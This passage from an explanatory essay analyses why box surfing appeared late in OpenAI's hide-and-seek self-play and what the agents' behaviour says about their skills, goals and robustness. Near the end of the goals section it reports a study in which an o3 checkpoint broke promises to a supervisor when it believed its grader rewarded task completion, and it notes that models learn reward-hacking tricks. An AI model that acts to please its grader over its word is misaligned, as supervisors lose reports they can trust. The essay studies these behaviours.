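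In the right-hand column, the behavior takes more than half the wait to double from one game in 1,000 to one in 500. At time 400 it still appears in only about one game in 200, so someone watching a sample of games could easily miss it. It then goes from 10% to 90% of games in 13 units of time, even though the payoff $D$ is the same throughout.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) attributes this slow start to the fact that a reinforcement learner produces its own training data, and an incompetent policy produces little worth learning from. The paper contrasts this with supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer every time, however rarely the learner would have chosen it. In the two-behavior model, that removes one factor of $p$. The behavior that starts at 0.1% then reaches 50% after about 4 units of time instead of 506, and starting at 1% saves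 only about one unit. The seekers might therefore have learned to surf quickly if somebody had shown them how.

In the model, the two explanations can also interact. Suppose surfing starts with a 1% share but is slightly worse than the alternative at first, with $D = -0.5$ for 100 units of time. Its share falls to about 0.5%. When the incentive changes to $D = 1$, surfing needs about 100 units to take off, instead of the 50 or so it would have needed from a 1% share. Seekers that spent tens of millions of games learning to fetch ramps may similarly have become less likely to try anything with a box.

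Lattimore's analysis suggests that training would not have completely erased the habit. As an action becomes very rare, the updates that raise or lower its score become negligible, so training is slow to eliminate or revive it.

### How real training differs from the model

The hide-and-seek runs did not follow this law exactly. PPO limits how far probabilities move in each round. The team also normalized the advantages in each buffer of games, so the effect of the gain from surfing depended on its size relative to the general spread of results, not its size in points. They used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny but consistent gradient can produce a step of ordinary size.

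In the best case, these changes would make a rare behavior grow by a roughly constant percentage per update, so a behavior that started ten times rarer would be delayed by only a fixed number of updates. But the gradient from a few surfing games is mixed with gradients from thousands of other games, and Adam scales its steps using the combined gradient. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also reports a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which helps keep rare actions from disappearing. The model's general shape may well carry over to the real runs, but fitting its formula to the 270 million games would be a mistake.

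The search is also harder than the model suggests because a real seeker has many more than two behaviors, and a mediocre one can delay learning the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the policy starts with 5% on the best action, 1% on an inferior one and 94% on the third, it is close to the optimum after 100 updates. When it starts with 1% on the best action and 5% on the inferior one, it first drifts toward the inferior action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. That delay is about seventy times as long, whereas the two-behavior model would have predicted about five times.

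Lattimore explains that the average update always favors the better option when there are only two. With more, it can favor an inferior option that is currently more common, as long as that option and the better one both beat most of what the policy does. When two good options are nearly equal, training can even settle on one more or less at random while it discards the bad ones, unless the learning rate is very small. The other then starts any later competition from a very low probability. Something like this could have happened when seekers first needed a way over the walls and learned to use ramps, leaving surfing very unlikely.

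The length of the chain of actions may also have delayed surfing. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyzes a sequence of decisions in which the right choice at one point increases reward only after the policy has learned the right choices elsewhere. Until then, training lowers the score of the right choice, so by the time that choice would help, it is rarer than it was under a random policy. Surfing closely resembles this problem. A seeker that climbs onto a box without knowing that it can grab and push it gains little except a better view, and loses time it could have used to look for a gap in the fort. Training may have discouraged the climb for that reason.

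It is also hard to assign credit to the early steps of a chain. In the hide-and-seek runs, the weight that the advantage estimate gives to later prediction errors shrinks by about 5% per time step. If a seeker drags a box to a ramp and sees a hider 50 steps later, the sighting gets only about 7% of its full weight in the direct estimate for that drag. The rest of the credit has to come from the value function, which must first learn that a seeker standing on a box is in a promising position. It can learn this only from games in which a seeker stands on a box and then does something useful with it.

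Baker and colleagues also lean toward slow search as the explanation. They call tool use a difficult exploration problem because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward, and they suggest that the agents needed so much experience because the reward does not directly describe the resulting behavior.

### How often must the trick happen by accident?

In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show why long chains take so much training to learn. One player gets a reward only for winning $n$ rounds in a row, and the game ends the first time this player fails to win a round. With random play, the chance of any reward is $1/3^n$, which is one in 729 for six rounds and one in 59,049 for ten.

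Box surfing also takes about six steps. Seekers already knew how to move boxes and climb ramps, so the steps are not one-in-three chances, but suppose for illustration that one game in 1,000 contains the whole chain by accident. The default batch in hide-and-seek had 64,000 fragments of ten time steps each, or about 2,700 games' worth of play. If it consisted of complete games, it would contain two or three examples of surfing on average, and about 7% of batches would contain none. A batch one eighth that size would average a third of an example, and about 72% of those batches would contain none.

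Batch size matters even though small-batch and large-batch runs include the same amount of surfing per million games. Each update also responds to chance differences among the other games, and these are larger relative to the signal when the batch is small. Because normalization and Adam keep the step size fairly constant, a batch without a single useful example still changes the policy. Several such updates in a row can undo what the last good one achieved.

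*A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020) offers theoretical support for this worry, noting that with too large a learning rate, the policy can wander near the best option indefinitely instead of settling on it. There is also direct evidence from StarCraft and simulated football, where *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports a critical batch size for nearly every task tested. Agents trained with smaller batches ended up playing poorly, while extra data well above the critical size brought no improvement and sometimes made learning less efficient.

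Accidental surfing may have been far rarer than one game in 1,000. At that rate, the 270 million games after ramp defense would have contained 270,000 examples, and it would be surprising if so many had so little effect for so long. A rate of one in a million would have produced only 270, or about one in every 375 batches. Nobody has published the real rate, and it probably changed as hiders got better at locking things.

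### What happened when the team changed the setup

Baker and colleagues ran several ablations, repeating the experiment with one part of the setup removed or changed. In many of these, they measured only how long the agents took to reach ramp defense.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Batch of 32,000 fragments instead of 64,000 | Ramp defense after only slightly more games |
| Batch of 16,000 or 8,000 | No ramp defense |
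| Value function sees only what the agent sees | No progress past ramp use |
| Separate policy for each agent | All six stages, but after more games |
| One agent per team, with random walls | Six stages |
| One agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shape, with random walls | Six stages |
| Teams of one to three, no walls | Four stages |
| One agent per team, no walls | Two stages |
| Separate locks for each agent, or a different minimum number of long boxes | Can require drastically more games |

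Halving the batch size once made little difference, but halving it again stopped the agents from reaching ramp defense. The paper says that these smaller runs never converged. OpenAI's own account is more careful and says that they did not get there "in the allotted number of episodes," so they might have succeeded eventually. Either way, a team that could run only these smaller batches would have reported at most three stages and would not have known that box surfing was possible.

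The value function result fits the same explanation. When the researchers restricted this network to what the agent itself could see, its estimates became noisier. With the same amount of compute, the agents never learned to defend against ramps, even though the incentive to lock them was just as strong.

Interference between skills is another possible explanation for the delay. Schaul and colleagues show that when one network learns several skills, progress on one can suppress the others, so the network learns them one at a time with long plateaus in between. In their simulations with eight skills, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. In hide-and-seek, the same network plays both hiders and seekers, so learning one role could have interfered with learning the other. If it had, giving every agent its own network should have sped up training, but training slowed down.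 This doesn't rule out interference entirely, because separate networks also lose the benefit of shared experience, and a seeker's own network still has to learn chasing, ramp use and surfing together.

Baker and colleagues present the versions with fewer stages as evidence that random variation helps skills emerge. Their results suggest that random walls in particular help. The agents reached all six stages with random walls, even when the researchers fixed the team size and the number and shape of the boxes, but never reached more than four without walls.

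In the version with no walls and teams of one to three, agents learned ramp defense, so seekers had the same reason to surf as in the main game, but surfing did not appear. A late incentive alone cannot explain this. Surfing may have been absent because hiders without walls to build against probably need more boxes for a fort, which leaves fewer for seekers to ride, or because the run ended too early.

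Random layouts could also have helped by shortening the chain in some games. If a loose box happens to be next to a ramp that the hiders have locked, the seeker can skip the first step. This is less likely with fixed layouts.

A later replication gives further reason to think the 380 million figure depends on the training setup. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) built a new training system and ran hide-and-seek with the original settings, network and learning method. They reached ramp defense up to five times faster than OpenAI had, and their fastest setup also needed fewer games. They think it needed fewer games partly because their system trained on data from more recent versions of the policy. When they doubled the size of the play area and kept the computing power the same, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. They measured progress only as far as ramp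 defense, so the replication gives no second figure for box surfing.

### Hiders that trapped the seekers

The best evidence that slow search can cause a delay this long comes from a different game. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets over the middle of a walled arena and changed the reward so that seekers gained 3 points for each pellet they collected and hiders lost 3. Each game lasted 200 time steps. Only the three hiders could move during the first 100, and they had seven long boxes to use. The hiders could not move during the last 60 steps, which left the seekers free to eat any pellets they could reach.

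The hiders went looking for the two seekers, which could not yet move, pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then brought a box to close the trap once the others were out of the way. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible, and they call the behavior completely surprising.

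The hiders learned this after about 70 billion samples. If a sample is one time step, that is 350 million games, close to the figure for box surfing. But here the incentive existed early, because no opponent had to discover three other strategies first. Motionless seekers could be pushed from the first game, and trapping them was worthwhile as soon as the hiders could collect food.

The timing also depended heavily on a minor rule. In the version above, hiders lost a point for getting too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion samples, and one hider would stay inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the trap took 140 billion samples to appear, four times as many. The hiders then learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers into the corner with a long box, which kept the hiders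 away from the wall but required them to handle another object.

In another variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food while out of sight, and each time they ate a pellet, a new one appeared somewhere in a central square. The best plan was to build a fort around the whole square. Hiders learned this after 15 billion samples when the square's sides were one sixth as long as those of the play area, and after 45 billion when they were one fifth as long. A small further increase, to one quarter, prevented the behavior altogether, and the hiders built a small fort and ignored the food.

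The area to enclose grows by only 44% from one sixth to one fifth, but the training time tripled. One would expect such a steep increase if success requires many steps to go right together. The failure at one quarter resembles the three-action example, in which the policy moves toward a mediocre option and away from the best one, although there it eventually left the mediocre option. All these figures are approximate, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied between runs.

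### The missing experiment

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing slow search in hide-and-seek itself. When a chain of steps is hard to complete from the beginning, starting some games partway along it can help. In their rock-paper-scissors game, this reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in the number of rounds to roughly proportional to it. They tried the same approach in a simplified hide-and-seek with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Their method saved situations from earlier games and restarted play from those where the agents seemed to have most to learn. It favored starts with the hiders already in the room when hiders were learning to build forts, and starts with the seeker close to the walls when seekers were learning to use the ramp.

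The agents reached ramp defense with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed. This supports the idea that much of the usual training goes into reaching useful situations, but the reduction is modest, and the experiment stopped at the fourth stage. The reduction could be much larger for box surfing, which takes a longer chain of steps.

No published experiment isolates the cause of the delay before box surfing. The ablations show that the onset of new strategies depended on the scale of training and the design of the game, but most provide no specific evidence about box surfing. A simple experiment could directly test whether the delay occurred mainly because the incentive to surf arose late. Researchers could train new seekers from scratch against hiders that already lock their ramps and no longer learn. The incentive would then exist as soon as the seekers could move around competently.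 If they still needed hundreds of millions of episodes to start surfing, a late incentive could not be the main cause.

A second test would start some games with a seeker already standing on a box beside a locked ramp. If surfing then appeared within a few million games, the hard part was getting onto the box. If not, the obstacle was more likely the final step of grabbing the box it was standing on and pushing. It would also help to count how often seekers ride a box by accident during the quiet period. The toy model predicts that this number would rise slowly long before anyone noticed surfing in the videos.

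## How far had the agents moved from their early behavior?

By the sixth stage, the agents' strategy, meaning what they did in the game, had changed five times, and play looked nothing like the clumsy chases at the start. Their skills, meaning what they could do in other tasks, had changed much less, judging by OpenAI's tests. The reward had not changed at all. The agents' goal, meaning what they acted toward, is separate from the reward and much harder to establish.

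### Five tasks outside the game

If fort building and box surfing had given the agents general abilities with objects, those abilities should have helped them in other tasks. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* tested this with five tasks that used the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result after hide-and-seek training |
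|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than after exploration training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both baselines |
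| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

For most tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a policy from hide-and-seek, meaning they continued its training on the new task. They compared it with two baselines. One learned the task from scratch. The other had first explored the arena alone, with a bonus for reaching situations it had rarely encountered, so it had experience of boxes but not of opponents.

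For object counting, by contrast, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier to extract the count from the agent's memory, so the test measured whether the memory already held the answer. The from-scratch baseline here was a frozen network with random parameters.

Hide-and-seek training helped on three of the five tasks, but only modestly. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not "drastically improve performance or convergence time."

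The oddest result came from the shelter construction task. Hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet a network that had never encountered a box learned the task slightly sooner. The task may have been too easy to show a difference in final score, since both networks ended up equally good at it, but that doesn't explain why the experienced builders had no head start.

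### The same tasks at each stage

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on policies saved from each of the six stages. On lock and return, the stage 6 policy did only 20% better than the stage 1 policy, after more than 430 million additional games. The researchers take this gain as a sign that the agents' memory improved.

The stage 1 policy did well on object counting, but later policies lost the ability. Perhaps keeping track of objects that disappear behind walls matters more when the game consists only of running and chasing. Whatever the cause, self-play rewards only what helps in the current game, so an ability that stops being useful can disappear.

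Performance on the two construction tasks was unrelated to stage. The stage 1 policy, which predates any tool use, learned to place boxes and build shelters about as well as policies with hundreds of millions of games of practice. Comparing the stages is more informative than comparing against the baselines, because the policies from all six stages learned in the same game. The agents apparently gained whatever hide-and-seek training contributed to the blueprint task before they built their first fort, and it was probably something basic, such as representing where objects are and moving around them.

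### Why practice in the game helped so little elsewhere

Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were entangled, meaning that the network did not represent a skill separately from the circumstances in which the agent used it. For example, a hider builds its fort during the preparation phase, usually against a wall and with seekers about to start moving. Training never required the network to separate the skill of dragging a box to a chosen spot from those circumstances.

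"Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula" conjectures that training helped on three of the tasks because the agent could reuse the network's features, its internal representation of the arena, while the other two would have required it to reuse whole skills. The results by stage fit the explanation about features. The explanation about skills makes sense for shelter construction but less so for object counting, in which the agent only watches.

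OpenAI expects more varied training to produce more reusable skills, and a later project at DeepMind supports this. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents on about 700,000 different games in simulated 3D worlds, with each agent receiving a description of its goal. They then fine-tuned the final agent on tasks they had designed by hand, for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes. Scores rose by 340% on average, while agents that trained from scratch for equally long got no reward at all on most tasks. (The 340% is presumably an average of each task's percentage gain, which tasks with low starting scores can dominate. As a share of the maximum conceivable reward, the rise was from 39% to 77%.)

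The agents did not train on hide-and-seek, although some of their training games involved trying to see another player. The researchers still found that the agents improved at both hiding and seeking as training continued. They played 13 saved versions of the agent against one another in every pairing and saw no sign of forgetting. The two projects differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but the contrast is what we would expect if training on a single game tends to produce skills that work only in that game.

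### Limits of the transfer tests

The hide-and-seek tests may understate what the agents had learned. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the final layer of each network to random values. That layer turns the network's features into action probabilities, so even an agent that was expert at building forts began the new task by moving more or less at random and had to learn from the results.

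Fine-tuning with a random final layer can also damage the rest of the network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning a whole image-recognition network with training only a new final layer. Averaged over ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was more accurate on images like those used for fine-tuning (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images that differed from them (59% against 66%). In their mathematical analysis of a simplified network, this loss occurs because the earlier layers change while the final layer is still learning, in ways that suit only the new training examples. Training the final layer first and then the whole network largely avoided the problem.

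This is a reason for caution about the hide-and-seek result, but it doesn't fully account for that result. Baker and colleagues scored agents on the same tasks they had fine-tuned them for, and ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better in that situation in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Still, Kumar and colleagues' two-step method would be easy to try on the hide-and-seek policies. Researchers could also keep the old final layer, since the new tasks used the same actions.

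The small number of runs also limits what these results can show. Baker and colleagues used three seeds per condition, and six for the blueprint task because its results varied more. With three runs per condition, all the pretrained runs would beat all the from-scratch runs one time in 20 even if pretraining made no difference. The suite involves many comparisons, so some of the slight differences could easily be chance. But three seeds would probably have been enough to reveal a dramatic benefit, and none appeared.

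### Why a new strategy is not a new goal

Chasing, climbing a ramp and surfing on a box are very different behaviors, but all of them are ways to get a hider into view. A seeker could produce the whole sequence while keeping that one goal, changing only its strategy as its abilities grew and its opponents blocked the easier methods.

The constant reward doesn't prove that the agents' goal stayed constant, though. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that an agent need not come to value reward itself. His argument concerns methods like PPO, in which reward affects the policy only through training updates. Once the hide-and-seek training ended, OpenAI could have stopped calculating the reward and the agents would have kept playing the same way.

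Turner argues that agents trained to get a lot of reward need not want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is the only red object in training, a policy that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. In hide-and-seek, a seeker's goal might be to see hiders, get close to them or get inside enclosed spaces. These coincide in many games, so the seeker's success does not show which goal it has.

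Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Box surfing doesn't meet that test, because the surfing seekers did find the hiders.

### What evidence about goals would look like

Researchers can identify an agent's goal only in situations where the candidate goals call for different behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such situations for agents trained with PPO. In the video game CoinRun, their agents earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. They could still play the game, but they had not learned to pursue the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training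 levels greatly reduced the problem.

Another of their experiments is closer to the question about forts and boxes. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. They had come to pursue keys for their own sake, and a hider could in principle come to build forts for the same reason.

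MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to put a number on how well a candidate goal explains behavior. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is justified to attribute a goal to a system insofar as doing so helps predict what it does. For a single decision with $n$ possible actions, their score is

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \left[\log \pi_U(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

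Here $\pi_U$ predicts the agent's action $a$ in situation $s$, assuming the agent pursues goal $U$ with some degree of skill and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The calculation uses the degree of skill that fits best. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.19 if it heads toward the cheese 80% of the time, 0.69 if it always does, and 0 if it moves at random.

On this measure, hiders could become much more goal-directed between stage 1 and stage 6 while "stay out of sight" remained the best description of their goal. But the score depends on the situation as well as the agent. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is zero for any goal the agent's actions cannot affect. A seeker facing a fort that is impossible to enter would therefore score zero for "see the hiders," even if the same network had caught them a game earlier.

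A recent experiment on language models shows what evidence of a change over training can look like. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while another copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between completing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

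The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests of coding style, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though less clearly on some tasks than others. Their preferences between users, company leaders and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. These results are evidence about what the models act toward, which a list of their new strategies could not have provided. Højmark and colleagues make a similar distinction for reward hacking, noting that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any general drive to please the grader.

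Researchers could change the game to test whether a seeker surfs on boxes only to find hiders. They could place an experienced surfer near a box and a locked ramp, with a hider in plain view. If the seeker just keeps the hider in sight, surfing is still a means to an end. If it heads for the box anyway, it may have come to pursue surfing for its own sake, like the agents that collected useless keys.

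Researchers could also switch an agent's role halfway through a game, since the shared network's observations indicated whether it was hiding or seeking. Stooke and colleagues similarly changed their agent's stated goal partway through 500 tasks, and it did almost exactly as well as when it started with the new goal. Baker and colleagues report no test of this kind. Their transfer tasks don't show what the agents had been pursuing under the old objective, because fine-tuning gave them a new one.

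## Do other long self-play runs keep finding new strategies?

Some long self-play runs keep finding new strategies over weeks of training. Others cycle through the same strategies or settle on a poor one, and self-play can leave even a very strong player with a serious weakness. The most direct evidence would be a second full run of hide-and-seek, but none of the follow-up projects described here reports all six stages.

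### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, reproduced two strategies, running and fort building, in a game where agents could fly. Flying made ramps pointless, so the researchers built rooms with doors and windows that hiders could block with movable props, and gave hiders extra reward for each opening they closed. They also made the arena harder by hand, in four levels, whereas OpenAI relied on the opposing agents to make the game harder. Without the levels, hiders were still only running away after 3.3 million steps.

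The paper's headline comparison is wrong because it treats games as steps. Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original. But OpenAI's hiders took 25 million games of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps. The new hiders therefore learned roughly 2,600 times faster, mostly because they were rewarded for closing doors, which made the behavior easier to learn.

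Physics exploits appeared in this project too. Seekers that hit a wall at high speed sometimes went through it. Training lasted on the order of 20 million steps, or several thousand games, so some exploits evidently don't need hundreds of millions. This one takes a single fast collision, while box surfing takes about six moves in the right order.

Mei and colleagues' reimplementation, which kept OpenAI's settings, is a much better replication, but they measured progress only as far as ramp defense. The evidence that box surfing appears late therefore comes only from OpenAI's own runs.

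Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of hide-and-seek rebuilt in Madrona, an engine that simulates many games at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It ran at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single GPU, so simulating the 91 billion steps before box surfing would take about 13 hours. OpenAI's whole system averaged about 260,000 steps per second up to the point where ramp defense appeared, but that figure includes the learning and Madrona's does not.

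A run in Madrona might not produce the same exploits, since it wouldn't use MuJoCo. Ramps might pass through walls more easily, less easily or not at all. Surfing could well still work, because it depends on how designers define movement and grabbing. In a simplified outline of the code, Shacklett and colleagues add the movement force to an agent's velocity without checking whether the agent is on the ground.

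In *Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019), only the hider learned. It trained for 8 million steps against a seeker that followed a fixed script, chasing the hider if visible, going to its last known position if not, and otherwise patrolling. The hider learned to avoid capture for the whole game 45% of the time, up from 0% with random play. But because the script was fixed, the seeker never improved in response to better hiding.

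### Runs that kept changing

The clearest example of continued change comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely from self-play, without any human games to imitate. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, who led the project, recalls that the program gradually discovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over a very long time. Later in its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero dropped some of them in favor of sequences that people didn't know, which professionals now study.

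Someone who stopped the run when the program was playing human joseki could easily have concluded that it had rediscovered good Go and finished learning. Silver attributes the later discoveries to millions of small, accumulated improvements, each of which the program starts using as soon as it works. This process is more gradual than the hide-and-seek stages suggest, though small changes can still add up to a visible switch from one opening to another.

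Skills also appeared in a surprising order. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training. A ladder is a long chase, often across the whole board, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn. So a strategy can appear late in self-play even if a person would find it easy, as locking the boxes did in hide-and-seek.

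Physical contests also produce new strategies. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018) trained simulated ants and humanoids to wrestle, kick a ball past a defender and get past an opponent trying to block them. Early on, the agents received extra reward for basics such as standing and moving, but the researchers phased this out and for most of the training rewarded only the result of the contest. The agents then learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents, although nobody had rewarded those moves directly. Competition alone produced the whole sequence of strategies in hide-and-seek, but here the early bonuses also contributed.

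Training in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds, lasted longer than in hide-and-seek. For DeepMind's 2021 project on open-ended learning, Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents there, and each new generation learned partly from the best of the one before. Agents in the last generation trained for about 200 billion steps, more than twice as many as the hide-and-seek agents took before box surfing appeared. They kept improving on games outside their training set, and by the end they earned some reward in all but a very few test games.

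The XLand agents had other players to adapt to, but a separate process also chose their training games and filtered out those that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. This makes it hard to say how much of their improvement was due to opponents. Getting better at hiding because other players get better at looking is an autocurriculum, while getting better because the system provides harder games at the right time is closer to good teaching.

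### Going in circles and getting stuck

A little algebra shows how the cycling that Leibo and colleagues warned about can go on forever in rock-paper-scissors. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the probabilities with which a player chooses rock, paper and scissors against a copy of itself. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, rock earns $s-p$ on average, since it beats scissors and loses to paper. Suppose that training makes each choice grow in proportion to both its current probability and its average score:

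$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(s-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(r-s), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = s(p-r)$$

The three percentage growth rates, $s-p$, $r-s$ and $p-r$, add up to zero, so the product $r \times p \times s$ never changes. A player who starts with 50% rock and 25% each of the others has a product of 1/32. The best strategy, one third of each, has a product of 1/27, so the player can never reach it. The player shifts toward paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each probability swings between about 19% and 50% indefinitely.

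Anyone watching this player would see a new favorite strategy again and again, although the player isn't getting anywhere.

The same example shows why the usual remedy of practicing against old versions works. Over a full cycle, the player chooses each option exactly one third of the time. Opponents drawn at random from the past therefore choose the options about equally often, so the player gains little by countering the latest strategy. Bansal and colleagues found that training their wrestlers against opponents from earlier in training worked better than always using the newest version.

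Hide-and-seek may have avoided cycles mainly because players can add a new strategy without giving up the old ones, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player who switches to paper has to give up rock. Hiders who learn to lock spare boxes, for example, can keep locking the ramps and building forts, as long as they have time for all three.

Self-play can also stop finding new strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other (defecting), whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a repeated version of this game, and Dharna and colleagues recount that ordinary learners, each improving its own play separately, defected continuously. Once both always defect, neither gains by being the first to cooperate, so there is no reason to expect more training of the same kind to help.

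Agents did find a better strategy with a different learning method, which took into account how their actions would change what the other player learned. They arrived at tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and betrays only after the other player has betrayed. Tit-for-tat had also been available to agents using the original method, but that method had no way of reaching it.

An opponent can also stop providing useful training. PAIRED, a training method that Dharna and colleagues describe, has an adversary set tasks for two agents and rewards it when one does much better than the other. This is meant to produce tasks that are hard for the weaker agent but clearly possible. When Dennis and colleagues tried this with simulated robots, the adversary seemed to distinguish between the agents and applied much stronger forces to the one that was supposed to fail. That agent could learn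 little from these tasks, and training didn't work.

### What self-play missed in Go

Beating copies of itself also doesn't show that an agent can beat opponents who play differently. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) froze some of the wrestlers and blockers from Bansal and colleagues' project and trained new opponents to beat them, using less than 3% as many steps as the originals had needed. In the blocking game, the new opponent often won without blocking anyone. It fell to the ground and moved its limbs in odd ways. The sight of this confused the runner, which fell over too. Runners that could not see the opponent's position did much better against it.

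*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) ruled out mediocre agents in a difficult simulation as the explanation for this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had learned mainly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Training the opponent took well under a fifth of the computing power used to train KataGo.

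Ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent at Go, but it beat KataGo with a trick. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones around some of the opponent's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save, and lost all of it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs that the opponent had never trained against.

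Self-play corrects mistakes that some version of the player can exploit. Many games of self-play probably failed to expose this one because both players shared it. Surrounding a ring is worthwhile only if the ring can be captured, so a copy of KataGo that evaluated the ring as safe was unlikely to attack it. Without those attacks, the defender had few games to learn from.

This problem is harder than the slow start of box surfing, because KataGo's own evaluations led it away from the positions that would have exposed its weakness. But after its developers added such positions to its training, KataGo became much better at handling the original attack.

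Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the version of KataGo that had trained on those added positions. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer. New attackers beat the three defenses in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, respectively. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring.

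As of 2024, the known patches stopped the attacks they were made for but failed against new ones. The second defense is the most relevant to hide-and-seek because it is also an arms race between two learners. It kept producing new attacks and defenses, but several rounds did not remove the underlying weakness. The 270 million quiet games of hide-and-seek therefore showed only that the hiders' defense held against the seekers they trained against, not that it was sound.

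### A plateau can come from the training settings

Learning can also stall for reasons other than a lack of new strategies or slow search. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) shows that some plateaus occur because each round of training changes the policy too much based on too little data. The policy then keeps moving around a good solution without settling on it, as Walton warned it might.

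They illustrate this with a simple problem in which a learner tries to reach the lowest point of a 50-dimensional bowl, but random noise disturbs its sense of direction. In each dimension, the update is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta(2x + \text{noise})$$

where $x$ is the distance from the lowest point and $\eta$ is the step size. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the learner eventually hovers around the lowest point with a variance of

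$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4(1-\eta)}$$

At the noise level Beukman and colleagues used, a step size of 0.9 leaves the learner a typical distance of 4.5 from the bottom, however long it runs. A step size of 0.1 reduces that distance to 0.5. A step size of 0.003 would eventually reduce it to below 0.1, but after 300 updates the learner would have covered only about five sixths of the way to the bottom. Using four times as much data for each update halves both the noise and the final distance.

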